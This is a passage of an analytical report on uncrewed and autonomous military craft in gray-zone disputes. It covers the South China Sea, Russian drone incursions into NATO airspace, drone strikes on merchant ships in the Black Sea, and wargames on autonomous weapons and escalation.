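American forces have tested similar craft nearby. Autonomous boats helped escort a US Army vessel during a 2026 exercise in the Philippines, according to *US Army tests autonomous boats during Philippine exercise* (Sampson, 2026).

Less is public about China's uncrewed craft. Filipino fishermen have hauled up several underwater drones since 2022, and the Philippine Navy said in 2025 that they were probably Chinese. Baker lists two other Chinese programmes. Shanghai University's Jinghai boats, built for surveying but also useful to a navy, reportedly operate in the seas around China. The AJX002, a very large underwater drone for laying mines, seems suited to the same waters and to the area around Taiwan, but this is an assessment of its capabilities, not a report that it has been deployed off the Philippines.

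In late May 2026 China also installed a floating platform, six metres square and fitted with an antenna, at Scarborough Shoal. Philippine officials said it was collecting maritime data illegally and might be a first step towards building an island. The platform was fixed in place, but as with a drone, Manila could have destroyed it without killing anyone. It sent diplomatic protests instead, and China removed the platform about three weeks later. So states do not automatically attack unattended objects, although Manila also had to consider the Chinese ships that patrol the shoal.

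On 16 June 2026, a Lightfish drone filmed a Chinese Type 052D destroyer about 105 kilometres northwest of Luzon, the main Philippine island. The Lightfish is an autonomous surface vessel small enough for one or two people to launch. AsiaOne's *Commercial sea drone captures footage of Chinese warship in Philippine waters* (2026) reports that Reuters verified the footage, which belonged to the drone's American maker, Seasats. The drone costs about $240,000 and the destroyer around a billion dollars. Seasats says its vessels have encountered Chinese destroyers and corvettes several times over the years.

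The encounter seems to have had no consequences. That is weak evidence of Chinese restraint, because the company says its drones sit so low in the water that ships often fail to notice them, and the destroyer's crew may not have seen this one. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it knew nothing about the matter. The Philippine embassy told "all parties" to avoid raising tensions, especially if they were trespassing in the Philippine EEZ, a warning that could apply to the American drone as well as the Chinese destroyer.

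### If a cutter sank one

Suppose a Chinese coast guard cutter sinks a Triton operating on the surface near Scarborough Shoal under Philippine Navy orders, and nobody is hurt.

Marcos's red line does not apply to the sinking of an uncrewed craft, because no Filipino has died. He could still decide to treat the sinking as serious, but his remarks in Singapore do not commit him to do so.

Under the treaty, the first question is whether the Triton is a "public vessel". Manila would say it is, and Washington could hardly disagree after calling its own underwater glider a "sovereign immune vessel" when China took it in 2016. If the Triton is only equipment, American lawyers could still argue that sinking navy equipment is an attack on the armed forces. Both arguments are plausible, and the 2023 guidelines help by covering the whole South China Sea.

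It is harder to say whether the sinking was an armed attack. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force qualify, though in 2003 it did not rule out that mining a single warship could be enough. The United States has long taken the broader view that any illegal use of force can be an armed attack. Gunfire that sinks a Philippine Navy craft, crewed or not, would probably count under the American view, but the sinking of a $3 million drone is unlikely to meet the court's standard.

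The method of attack would also matter. A captain who rammed the Triton could call it a collision with an object that had nobody on board to answer a warning, but could not explain firing a deck gun that way.

China would dispute that the Philippines had any business there. It would probably call the sinking law enforcement in its own waters, as it did with the water cannon in December. *MAV-ISR* (2025), an article from a law school in Chongqing, sets out a legal argument for this: a coastal state may take necessary measures against foreign surveillance drones in its EEZ, and immunity does not prevent it from doing so. The article also presents the opposite view. The waters off Luzon are in the Philippine EEZ, so the first view would serve Manila better than Beijing there, and it would equally justify removing a Chinese drone.

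The treaty does not provide a judge to settle this. Manila would have to ask for help, and Washington would then decide what its commitment required, which need not be military action. Manila did not invoke the treaty in June 2024 over the ramming and boarding of a crewed navy boat, so it would be very unlikely to do so over a drone. The most likely result is a protest, an American statement of support and an argument over who pays for the drone.

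### Presence without sailors

The case for Philippine drones is that they can keep watch in places where the country cannot keep ships. The Philippines has far fewer large patrol ships than China, and each one it sends exposes a crew to ramming and water cannon. A Triton can watch a reef for a month without putting a crew at risk. Bridgette Walker, the American chargé d'affaires in Manila, argued at the handover that watching for illegal fishing and gray-zone activity required persistence that "no single ship or aircraft can provide alone". If China rammed a drone, it might cost Manila $3 million, whereas ramming a patrol ship could kill someone and require the decision that Marcos has promised to make.

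Drones also make good witnesses. A cutter that sank one might appear in the last pictures it sent.

Surveillance drones cannot replace the missions that lead to most of the confrontations, so Manila would still have to send crews for the work China most wants to stop. A drone cannot deliver fuel to fishermen at Scarborough. On 5 December, one could have filmed the Chinese research ship but could not have ordered it to leave.

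The opposing argument is that drones give Beijing a target it can destroy without killing anyone. Until now, a Chinese captain who went further than water cannon risked causing a death and the consequences Marcos had attached to one. China could sink an uncrewed boat, wait for the protest, and sink another, much as Robinson feared with seizures. *MAV-ISR* argues that states find it psychologically easier to use such craft in disputed waters because they are cheap and carry little political risk. China could likewise find it easier to destroy them.

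If China sank several Philippine Navy drones and neither ally treated this as an attack, Beijing might conclude that the treaty's promise to defend public vessels meant little for crewed ones either. Baker warns that a state that misjudges what force its opponent is prepared to use in return can set off a confrontation neither side expected. A Chinese captain who had sunk drones without consequence could make that mistake by attacking a crewed vessel.

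Manila could also absorb far fewer losses than Washington did over Yemen, because losing one Triton would cut the Philippine Triton fleet by a quarter. Cheaper craft such as the Lightfish would help, since Manila could buy about 13 for the price of one Triton.

China also has reasons to leave the drones alone. Shooting at a Philippine Navy craft would be the first gunfire in a campaign that has achieved much without any, and it would set a precedent that endangers China's own drones. But the Triton can carry weapons as well as cameras, and a Chinese captain who sees one on the surface can't tell which it has, which gives him a reason not to leave it alone.

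## Russian drones in NATO airspace and sea drones off Bulgaria

Several European governments have had to decide how to respond to drones in or near their territory, while Manila has not yet had to do so over a sunken drone. In September 2025 Polish and allied forces shot down Russian drones over Poland. In the autumn of 2026 drones hit merchant ships off Romania and Bulgaria, sinking four and killing sailors. Russia and Ukraine are openly at war, so their drone attacks on each other are not gray-zone harassment. But Poland, Romania and Bulgaria are at peace, and after each incident their governments had to work out whose drone it was and whether it was there on purpose.

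### Nineteen drones over Poland

Russian crewed aircraft entered NATO airspace long before Russian drones did. *A Three-Body Problem* (Graef and Oliker, 2025), a brief for the Deep Cuts Commission, an arms-control group, cites counts of military encounters between Russia and NATO that rose from fewer than 300 in 2014 to nearly 500 in 2019. The counts include many kinds of encounter besides airspace violations. Graef and Oliker attribute most of the encounters to navigational or technical errors, inexperience, or routine moves that both sides understood. The allies usually sent fighters to escort crewed aircraft away, tracked drones, and protested about both.

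On the night of 9 September 2025, at least 19 Russian drones flew into Poland from Belarus. Poland and its allies shot down up to four, the first time NATO had destroyed Russian drones over a member's territory. Most seem to have been Gerberas, a cheap model that Russia often sends with armed drones to draw Ukrainian fire. Investigators did not find that any had been armed. A Gerbera normally follows a route programmed before launch, so these probably had no remote pilot.

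Poland asked for an emergency meeting of the UN Security Council and invoked Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which lets a member call the others together when it thinks its security is threatened. NATO launched Eastern Sentry, a mission to deter further incursions and intercept them if necessary. Poland also investigated whether a missile from one of its F-16s had destroyed a house.

The Kremlin first denied sending the drones and said it was open to a joint investigation. Days later, Russian diplomats reportedly told British, French and German officials that the incursions were a response to Ukrainian drone attacks inside Russia. If that report is accurate, the denial was false. Belarus, Russia's ally, had warned Poland that drones were coming, and its chief of staff said jamming had thrown them off course. The warning is some evidence against the view that Moscow and Minsk planned a test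 together. Donald Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake, but Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, replied that it was not.

The lack of warheads on the drones that reached Poland fits both a deliberate test and an accident. Someone may have sent unarmed drones to test NATO without killing anyone, or decoys may stray more easily because Russia has less reason to protect a cheap decoy against jamming. These drones were probably not a random sample of those Russia launched that night. If, for illustration, half of the drones launched were armed and 19 strayed at random, the chance that all 19 would be unarmed is one in 2^19, or about one in 520,000.

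Ten days after the Polish incursion, Estonia reported that three crewed Russian aircraft had flown 10 kilometres into its airspace and stayed for 12 minutes. NATO judged the incursion deliberate and Estonia also invoked Article 4, but nobody fired. Estonia's chief of defence said shooting the jets down could have been a strategic mistake. The difference from Poland's response is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's finding that officers would fire sooner on a drone than on a crewed jet behaving the same way. The comparison is imperfect because Polish commanders could not know that the drones were unarmed, and similar-looking drones strike Ukrainian cities.

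Russia also denied the Estonian violation, so governments can deny incursions by crewed aircraft too. But Estonia did not have to establish whose jets they were, and a lost signal would be a weak explanation for a pilot spending 12 minutes in another country's airspace.

### Firing on strays

On 15 December 2025 Turkish F-16s shot down an unidentified drone that had approached from the Black Sea. Turkey had dealt with drifting mines and sea drones since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but this was the first aerial threat it had destroyed, according to *Turkish defense ministry describes tricky shoot-down of wayward drone* (Yaylali, 2025). The drone was small and hard to see on radar, so Turkish forces combined data from several types of sensors to track it. The defence ministry said the pilots followed standing rules of engagement for airspace violations. It did not say where they fired or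 who had been controlling the drone.

The drone broke into very small pieces over a wide area. The ministry did not name an owner but warned both Russia and Ukraine to be more careful. Shooting down a drone can thus destroy the evidence of who sent it, making it harder for a government to hold the sender responsible and easier to avoid doing so if it prefers.

Some stray drones have belonged to a friendly country. On 8 August 2026 a drone exploded in Bulgarian airspace near Kardam. Two days later Bulgaria's foreign ministry said it was most likely a Maya, a decoy that Ukraine's armed forces use (The Sofia Globe, *Bulgaria's Foreign Minister holds talks with Ukrainian ambassador over drone incident*, 2026). Ukraine had no obvious reason to test Bulgaria's defences, so the incident was almost certainly spillover from the war.

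Governments can also blame the wrong country. When drone sightings disrupted several European airports in late 2025, many people suspected Russia. Graef and Oliker report that later investigation found no clear link and that some of the objects were not drones. A separate inquiry into drones over military airfields found apparent links to freighters with Russian crews. Retaliating against Russia over the airport sightings would probably have been a mistake, but governments would have missed the freighters if they had dismissed every sighting as panic.

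Individual allies have become more willing to fire on drones but have not clearly adopted a common rule. Tusk said in September 2025 that Poland would shoot down objects that violated its airspace. That December, Graef and Oliker were still urging allies to harmonise their rules of engagement. By 18 October 2026 Romania had shot down two suspected Russian drones over its territorial sea, according to related news listed with The Maritime Executive's *Is Russia Probing NATO Weakness in the Black Sea?* At least three countries, Poland, Turkey and Romania, had moved away from the old practice of tracking drones and protesting afterwards.

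### Attacks on merchant ships

Russia and Ukraine both stepped up attacks on civilian shipping in July 2026, according to *Rocking the boat* (2026), a commentary from the Warsaw research institute OSW. Late that month, Ukraine suspended work at its Black Sea ports and sent its grain through Danube river ports instead. The grain ships reach the sea through Romania's Sulina Canal and then sail south past Romania and Bulgaria, which brought the war on Ukraine's trade into waters next to two NATO members.

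Ambrey, which advises shipowners on security, counted 137 Ukrainian and 92 Russian attacks on ships between July and September. In October it counted five Ukrainian and 38 Russian attacks, according to MarineLink's *Black Sea Maritime War Spreads as NATO Faces Growing Security Threat* (2026), a Reuters analysis. Russia's monthly rate had risen by only about a quarter, from 31 to 38, but drones were now hitting ships near Romania and Bulgaria, and Reuters counted nine such attacks in October.

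Several of the drone strikes killed people. gCaptain's *Three Ships Struck By Drones In Black Sea Near Romanian Shipping Canal* (2026) reports two deaths on the *Royad Mammadov*. Murdoch's *Drone strike sinks cargo ship near Romania, killing Ukrainian sailor* (2026) describes the sinking of the *Khoryv*. The Insider's *Drones attack three commercial vessels off the coast of Romania* (2026) reports that searchers found remains, believed to be those of six sailors, on the burned-out tanker *Wine Trader*.

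| Date in 2026 | Ship and flag | Where | Dead or missing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early October | *Royad Mammadov*, Turkey | Romanian EEZ | 2 | gCaptain |
| About 6 October | *Alfa Watan*, Togo | Bulgarian EEZ | 10 | The Maritime Executive |
| 13 October | *HS Dignity*, Guinea-Bissau | Bulgarian EEZ | 11 | The Maritime Executive |
| 15 October | *Wine Trader*, San Marino | Romanian EEZ | 7 | The Insider |
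| 23 October | *Khoryv*, Comoros | Just outside Romanian territorial waters | 4 | Murdoch |

These five attacks left 34 people dead or missing. Officials and reporters seldom said how the drones were controlled.

### The *Contship Jet*

On 28 October three sea drones hit the *Contship Jet*, a Greek-owned, Liberian-flagged container ship sailing from Haifa, Israel, to Constanța, Romania. The ship was in Bulgaria's contiguous zone, the strip between 12 and 24 nautical miles from the coast where a state may enforce laws such as those on immigration and customs but has less control than in its territorial waters. The ship was carrying 421 containers and sank hours later.

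Bulgarian authorities said a French patrol aircraft spotted the drones about half an hour before the impact, which gave the crew time to evacuate (Cook 2026, *Russian drones sank civilian ship on NATO’s doorstep, official says*). But Ambrey relied partly on a video that a crew member reportedly filmed on board as a drone approached, so some of the crew may still have been on the ship when the attack began. All 18 crew members, 14 Filipinos and four Ukrainians, reached the port of Varna safely.

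Footage verified by Reuters shows a sea drone running alongside the ship before turning towards its hull. *Greek Containership Sunk by Naval Drones Off Bulgaria* (Schuler, 2026) reports that Ambrey concluded from the manoeuvres that someone was steering the drone remotely. If so, the operator probably had the ship on a screen and chose to ram it, whereas a Gerbera can stray into Poland because its navigation fails.

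The footage did not establish who operated the drone. Ambrey thought it was probably a variant of the Russian Murena-300S. Andriy Ryzhenko, a former senior Ukrainian naval officer, said it resembled no Ukrainian model he knew, though he is not a neutral source. Moscow had denied involvement in earlier attacks and did not immediately comment on this one.

A week later, an anonymous NATO official made the strongest attribution, telling Newsweek that features of the drones' electronics showed they were Russian-made and that a second intelligence source had identified them as Russian with "100 percent certainty". The official gave no further detail, so nobody outside the alliance can check the claim. Russia was almost certainly responsible. Someone else could in principle have operated Russian-made drones, but no one has suggested a plausible candidate.

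Bulgaria's government was more cautious. Prime Minister Rumen Radev did not confirm that Russia was responsible but promised to summon the Russian ambassador if investigators established that it was. Military prosecutors opened a case on the use of prohibited methods of warfare, according to Bulgaria On Air's *Атаката срещу Contship Jet*.

### Proving whose drone it was

Two weeks before the *Contship Jet* sank, Radev told parliament that Ukraine had no reason to attack its own ships and crews and that logic pointed to Russia, but "we cannot prove it", according to The Sofia Globe's *Radev* (2026). When he put the argument to the Russian ambassador, Eleonora Mitrofanova, she replied that she had no information from her defence ministry and could not rule out "a provocation by a third party", as The Sofia Globe's *Bulgarian PM holds talks with Russian ambassador after latest drone attacks*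 (2026) reports. With no captured crew and no pilot to identify, Bulgaria had little to answer her with.

Her suggestion is hard to reconcile with what Russia did elsewhere. Its defence ministry published video of the strike on the *Wine Trader* and claimed the tanker was carrying military cargo for Ukraine. San Marino's maritime authority said the tanker was empty. The strike took place about 24 kilometres from Sulina, just outside Romanian territorial waters. Russia was thus willing to acknowledge an attack that it could present as part of its war with Ukraine, while denying that it was targeting Ukraine's neighbours. The video also makes it much more likely that Russia carried out the similar attacks nearby.

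Physical proof takes time to gather and analyse. The Sofia Globe's *Drone debris found on Chelsea-3 ship attacked in Bulgaria’s Black Sea EEZ* (2026) reports that a week after drones hit the *Chelsea 3* on 13 October, Bulgaria's transport minister announced that searchers had found drone debris on board and that Bulgarian or foreign specialists would analyse it. When a ship sinks, much of the evidence is lost with it. Even a certain identification comes after the first shock has passed, which makes a hasty response less likely but also benefits the attacker.

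Much of what the allies sent was meant to close this gap. ACTMedia's *NATO will deploy additional resources in Black Sea following drone attacks* (2026) reports that NATO's ambassadors met on 20 October and that the alliance announced more resources for surveillance, reconnaissance and investigation. Δημητράτος (2026) reports in *Το ΝΑΤΟ αναπτύσσει αεροσκάφη και drones στη Μαύρη Θάλασσα* that member states sent or promised teams to analyse the explosives. France moved a patrol aircraft to Romania, and the United States sent at least one P-8. Aircraft were easier to send than ships because Turkey controls the passage of warships into the Black Sea.

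Lack of proof does not explain all the caution, because a government can also demand proof to avoid a decision it does not want to make. In August, Bulgaria took only two days to name a probable Ukrainian model, and it accepted "most likely" as sufficient. It had wreckage on land to examine, but blaming a friendly government for a stray decoy also carried far less risk than accusing Russia of killing sailors. The Sofia Globe described Radev's policy towards Moscow as extremely cautious before any of this evidence was available. Romania went further and blamed Russia for "systematic" attacks on civilian ships, and its president blamed Russia for the *Khoryv*. Even so, Romania generally declined to attribute individual strikes without forensic evidence.

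### Choosing a proportionate response

Even with the proof, Radev would have had to find a proportionate response. The *Contship Jet* attack destroyed a ship and its cargo but killed nobody. If a government judges proportion by comparing deaths, as Trump did in 2019 after Iran shot down the Global Hawk, any strike that killed Russians would have been excessive. Bulgaria could not retaliate against the drones, which had blown up, and the people who launched them were presumably at a base or on a ship with others. Diplomatic protests, sanctions and a criminal case would have been proportionate but would not have stopped the next drone.

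It was also unclear which country had suffered the loss. Under the law of the sea, Liberia, where the owners had registered the ship, was responsible for protecting it outside Bulgaria's territorial waters, and Bulgaria was not. Greece had an interest because the owners were Greek, and Romania had one because the cargo was going there. No government had lost enough to feel obliged to act alone.

The lack of deaths does not fully explain the mild response, because the lethal attacks of October did not lead to retaliation against Russia either. Most of the dead and missing off Bulgaria were Syrians or Egyptians on ships flying the flags of Togo and Guinea-Bissau. Radev called the attack on the *Chelsea 3* a "turning point" because the ship was Ukrainian-owned and flew the flag of Malta, an EU member. He did not mention the number of casualties. In these cases the victims' nationality seems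 to have mattered at least as much as whether anyone died. Marcos's red line is similarly limited, since it covers only Filipinos.

Shooting at an approaching drone avoids most of these difficulties. It kills nobody, and the defender does not need to know who owns a drone that is heading for a ship. This may be why Turkey, Poland and Romania have all fired at drones while no government has struck back at the people behind the ship attacks. But drones are hard to stop in time. Bulgaria's naval commander, Kiril Mihaylov, said his forces could not prevent the attack on the *Contship Jet* even though the French aircraft had alerted them beforehand. Radev had told parliament that radar could not cover the whole Bulgarian EEZ. Romania's defence minister, Stefan Radu Oprea, asked the allies for patrol aircraft and counter-drone equipment in November, after fighters had taken off twice in one evening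 and drones had still hit three ships.

### Probing or spillover

Some analysts see the attacks as a test of NATO. Iulia Joja of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that Russia was testing red lines, knowing that the West would respond as mildly as it could. Ryzhenko thought Russia mainly wanted to cut Ukraine's exports and that testing NATO came second. The NATO official's working assumption was that Russia was deliberately attacking merchant ships but did not necessarily intend to do so inside members' territorial waters.

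The locations of the attacks support Ryzhenko's order of priorities. The attacks moved west after Ukraine's grain shipments did, and many of the ships that drones hit in October were sailing to or from the Sulina Canal or waiting near it. Radev thought whoever was choosing the targets knew exactly what they were hitting, and he did not expect attacks on Bulgarian ships. If the main purpose had been to test NATO, the attackers would have had a reason to hit a Bulgarian or Romanian ship, but these reports do not describe such an attack.

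The *Contship Jet* fits this pattern less well, since it was sailing from Israel to Romania. The Romanian port of Constanța handles goods for Ukraine, so the attackers may have suspected the cargo was headed there, but Russia did not say so. In August, a sea drone had approached Neptun Deep, Romania's offshore gas project. That looks more like probing than an attack on Ukrainian trade, though no one has publicly identified the drone.

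In November the attacks came closer to shore. OSW describes Russia's strikes of 13 to 15 November as its first large-scale attacks inside Romanian territorial waters. On 14 November drones hit the Greek-flagged tanker *Eviapetrol V* 7.4 kilometres from Sulina, then two more ships. OSW says the targets that weekend were bound for Ukrainian ports, but The Insider found from tracking data that all three ships hit on the 14th had declared the Moldovan port of Giurgiulesti as their destination. Romanian officials blamed the war but did not say whose drones they were.

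This looks like escalation after a weak response, as Joja's argument would predict, but the ships had also moved. After the October attacks, more captains stayed close to the Bulgarian coast, hoping territorial waters would protect them, and others were waiting off Sulina for their turn in the canal. An attacker following ships would have ended up inside the 12-mile line without aiming for it. Even so, whoever launched these drones did not stop at that line, as a government worried about NATO's reaction would have.

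The 14 November attack killed nobody, but it still affected trade. The *Eviapetrol V* had been due to load about 6,500 tonnes of sunflower oil in Moldova. Ninety minutes after the strike, its crew changed the declared destination to Piraeus and headed for Greece.

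## Wargames with weapons that act on their own

Someone was probably steering the sea drone that sank the *Contship Jet*, and remote pilots flew the drones in Lin-Greenberg's experiments. An encounter could go differently if software chose the craft's actions. Most of the evidence comes from wargames, especially one RAND ran on deterrence and one Stanford researchers ran on a misfire near Taiwan. Two sea drones have also fought each other in the Black Sea, although people seem to have controlled both.

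### One close approach, with and without a pilot

Imagine an uncrewed patrol boat with a machine gun, keeping watch near a disputed reef. A foreign militia boat with six men aboard turns towards it from a kilometre away at 30 knots and will reach it in about 65 seconds. The men may want to ram the drone, board it or just frighten its owners.

A remote pilot sees the boat on a screen, perhaps a second late if the signal travels by satellite. She hails it over a loudspeaker and calls her commander, because her rules of engagement require permission to fire. The call may use up half the time. But she may also know that the same boat charged and veered off yesterday, or that her government is in talks with the other one, which helps her interpret the approach. At 200 metres, with 13 seconds left, she still can't be sure what the boat will do, but she probably waits, because if she is wrong she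 loses only a machine.

Software could measure the boat's speed and course almost at once and fire within a second or two. That speed does little to help it tell a bluff from a ramming, because the two look the same on radar until the boat turns. Telling them apart takes context, and software has only the context that its designers or operators gave it. Current AI models can interpret speech and describe a scene, so an autonomous craft could in principle interpret a shouted reply. It would still have to judge whether the speaker meant it, and the men in the boat would have to realise that the craft had understood them. CNAS (2024) notes that analysts also worry about brittle algorithms, which work in testing but fail in unfamiliar conditions.

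If someone jams the radio link, the piloted craft does whatever its makers programmed, perhaps stopping or heading home, and nobody can fire its gun. An autonomous craft carries on with its mission, but if the militia captain apologises to its owners by radio, they can't pass the message on to it. Militaries still have good reason to want craft that work without a link. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, compared remotely operated and fully autonomous land vehicles and found that opponents could easily exploit the weaknesses of the remotely operated ones.

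Software also has advantages in this encounter, because it does not panic or seek revenge for dead colleagues. Since the boat is empty, its owners could also forbid it from ever firing in its own defence, and then the 65 seconds would hardly matter. Speed matters much more when the craft is guarding a crewed ship.

If the drone opens fire and kills the six men, investigators can ask a remote pilot what she saw and who gave permission. With an autonomous craft, responsibility is spread among the commander who switched on the weapon, the officials who approved it and the engineers who built it. In *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, Kahn (2023) points out that governments have no established protocols for such accidents and argues that they need a framework with ways out of a crisis. The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do in either case, but a government that had ordered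 an autonomous craft to shoot could easily blame the software, and the claim would be hard to check. Britain accepted Russia's story of a technical malfunction after the missile incident of 2022.

### RAND's game in a future Asia

RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, examined these problems in a wargame. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the researcher Yuna Wong describes a scenario in which China was the dominant power in its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four had autonomous systems and artificial intelligence. The designers wanted to know whether a crisis could escalate at machine speed if machines made decisions that fast.

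*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) reports a wargame in which, according to RAND's list of findings, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

Players also put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal resolve and commitment. A government that gives its weapons more freedom is in effect warning its rival that it may be unable to stop them, a version of what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. The threat works only if the danger is real, and weapons with that freedom can act on a misreading before anyone has time to reconsider.

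A setting is also a poor signal, because nobody can see it from outside. A rival captain can see a warship train its guns on him, but he has only the owner's word that a drone is now choosing its own targets, and the owner may be bluffing. Wong and colleagues also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding the human signals involved in deterrence, especially signals meant to calm things down. An article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, argues that strategists must now think about humans deterring machines, machines deterring humans and machines deterring each other.

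The RAND team also concluded that crewed systems may be better for deterrence than uncrewed ones. This fits the casualty threshold, since an attack on an uncrewed ship does not cross it. *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, a study by the American naval research centre CNA, likewise treats crewed and uncrewed systems as not equivalent in maritime competition. Yet the RAND game suggested that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker security commitment. Both findings could be true if rivals worry about killing sailors while allies judge a commitment by other things, such as a treaty or the total force nearby.

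Wong and colleagues called their work exploratory and recommended playing more scenarios. One game is enough to show that machine speed can cause unintended escalation, but not how often it would. The same players might also have escalated without autonomous systems, only more slowly. The researchers also suggested looking at past accidents. In March 2003, for example, the computer of an American Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew made the final decision to fire, with little time to check the classification, and killed both airmen.

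### A misfire near Taiwan

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had people set a policy in advance for the choice that the Patriot crew faced. The 214 players had backgrounds in universities, intelligence, military service or government. They formed 48 teams, each acting as a committee of deputy cabinet officials advising the American president. For comparison, the researchers also had three OpenAI language models, all since superseded, play the game separately.

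The scenario begins with a crisis over Taiwan in 2026. Chinese militia boats manoeuvre dangerously close to an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near the Taiwan Strait. When a destroyer with a mechanical fault tries to return to port, the boats crowd it, and militiamen fire light weapons at a helicopter bringing extra guards. Nobody is hurt, and the American commander does not return fire. His crews are tired, and their defences cannot respond quickly enough to so many threats.

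The commander asks for permission to use a new AI-enabled system that links all the ships' defensive weapons. A person can make the final decision to fire, or the system can act fully autonomously, which improves combat effectiveness by 25 to 30%. The president's priorities, in order, are to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis. The teams could pick any combination of seven orders.

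| Order | Classification |
|---|---|
| Fire at Chinese vessels close to the carrier group | Aggressive |
| AI chooses the target and fires | Aggressive |
| AI chooses the target, a human fires | Aggressive |
| A human chooses the target and fires | Aggressive |
| Hold fire unless fired upon | De-escalatory |
| Hold fire without the president's approval | De-escalatory |
| Hold fire at all costs | De-escalatory |

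Lamparth and colleagues mostly report the human choices relative to the models'. The teams of human experts chose "hold fire unless fired upon" less often than any of the three models did, so they were more willing to shoot first. They were also less inclined than the two newer models to let the AI pick targets for a human to fire at.

The researchers told some teams that the system assessed threats correctly 95 to 99% of the time, and others that it did so 70 to 85% of the time. They also varied how well the ships' crews had trained with it. Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on what the human teams recommended. That is worrying if it means that experts pay little attention to error rates. Over three days the carrier group has hundreds of incidents with Chinese boats and aircraft. If the system assessed 200 incidents once each, it would make 2 to 10 mistakes at the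 higher accuracy and 30 to 60 at the lower. Even at 99% accuracy, there would be an 87% chance of at least one mistake, though some mistakes would be missed threats rather than shots at harmless boats.

The sample may have been too small to reveal the effect. If the 48 teams split evenly, 24 had the accurate system and 24 the inaccurate one. For an order that about half of the teams chose, the two groups would have had to differ by about 28 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

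In the second part of the game, the president lets the system fire autonomously, whatever the team advised. After three days, a destroyer in the network opens fire on militia boats and causes heavy casualties. The researchers told every team that the system had not performed as intended. Chinese social media users hail the dead as heroes and call for the United States to be punished. Some teams then learned that China was pulling its boats back and calling for calm, while others learned that it was claiming control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan. This difference did change what the players recommended, so after an accidental killing they paid attention to what the other government seemed to want.

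Teams that had chosen aggressive orders before the misfire had a 94% chance of responding aggressively after it, compared with 65% for teams that had chosen de-escalatory orders. These figures are less alarming than they sound, because a team could count as aggressive without recommending that anyone open fire. For the second part, the researchers classed diplomacy and economic incentives as de-escalatory and everything else as aggressive, including deterrence to preserve the status quo, gathering intelligence and increasing arms production. They acknowledge that the classification is subjective and use it only to compare players.

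Nobody played China, so the game could not test whether Beijing would accept a malfunction as an excuse. The misfire happened in every game, so it also could not show whether the players' own rules would have prevented it. Lamparth and colleagues concede that most players had an American perspective. In its slides for players, the Hoover Institution (2023) asked them to respect the game's structure even where it seemed counterintuitive or unrealistic.

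Most importantly, the game had no comparison with human error. No team read a version in which a tired sailor killed the militiamen, so the game cannot show whether people respond differently when software causes the deaths. The weapon was also on a crewed ship and the victims were in crewed boats, so the game is about autonomous firing rather than uncrewed craft.

Two wargames come close to the subject but don't make that comparison. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) examined how long-range autonomous submersibles could help the United States in a conflict over Taiwan. They showed promise for prewar surveillance, dealing with mines and swarm attacks at chokepoints, but were vulnerable in the shallow strait. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. They argue that nobody yet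 knows why AI players escalate, and that researchers need to find out. Their AI players take the place of political leaders, which is different from a patrol boat deciding whether to fire on a militia crew.

A better experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers could describe the same close approach and the same six deaths to two groups, tell one group that a remote pilot had fired and the other that software had, and ask each what its government should do.

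### Two sea drones in the Black Sea

In early September 2026, a Ukrainian sea drone sank a Russian one. Sutton (2026), in *World’s First Naval Drone Duel Results In Ukrainian Success*, calls it the first time one uncrewed surface vessel had destroyed another in combat. The Ukrainian boat was a Sargan-3000 with a 12.7 mm machine gun on a Protector mount made by the Norwegian company Kongsberg. Sutton identifies the Russian boat as an improved Zafir, a small, fast craft that carries explosives and rams its target.

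Ukraine's military intelligence found the Russian boat, according to *First-Ever Naval Drone Battle* on the Ukrainian defence news site Militarnyi. The Sargan opened fire from about a kilometre away. The Russian boat tried to escape, but the gunfire disabled it, and the Sargan then sank it at point-blank range. The account depends on a video that the Ukrainian Navy published on 12 September without saying where the fight took place. *The first USV duel* (2026), an article on the defence site Warsight, does not settle whether the clash in the footage was unscripted.

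Cawley (2026), in *First ever battle between two autonomous naval drones 'won' by Ukraine*, called the boats autonomous, although the same headline includes the phrase "remote weapon turret". The evidence suggests that people controlled both boats. Militarnyi writes that the Sargan's operator chose the Russian boat's radio antennas as one of the first targets, apparently to cut off its remote control. Kongsberg's (2026) product sheet for a naval version of the Protector lists wireless operation as a feature. In October the same type of boat and gun shot down a Russian Shahed drone, and Vivdych (2026), in *Sea drone vs. air drone*, described that fight as "operator against operator".

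It is less certain how the Russian side controlled its boat. Sutton explains that Russian sea drones work closely with Geran drones, the Russian version of the Shahed, which carry cameras and can relay radio signals to boats beyond the normal range. The Zafir's attempt to escape is consistent with a remote pilot having seen the Sargan, but a programmed evasive manoeuvre might look much the same. Either boat may have had software that helped it hold a course or steady a gun, but nothing in these accounts suggests that software decided to open fire.

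In November, the Ukrainian Navy reported a second fight, which took place at night. Militarnyi's *Sargan 3000 Naval Drone Destroys Second Russian USV Using RWS* (2026) again credits naval operators with finding and destroying the Russian boat.

Shooting at antennas works well against a remotely piloted boat but much less well against one that can finish its mission alone. Sutton expects both sides to change their tactics after the September fight, and giving the boats more autonomy would be an obvious change.

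### Machines answering machines

The Warsight article says uncrewed systems are appealing because they separate combat power from the risk of human casualties. The September fight is an excellent example, since one of the two boats sank and neither had a crew aboard. It may also have saved lives, because Militarnyi thinks the Zafir was probably on its way to attack merchant ships or ports near Odesa. But it took place in an open war, so it cannot show how rivals in a gray-zone dispute would react to such a fight.

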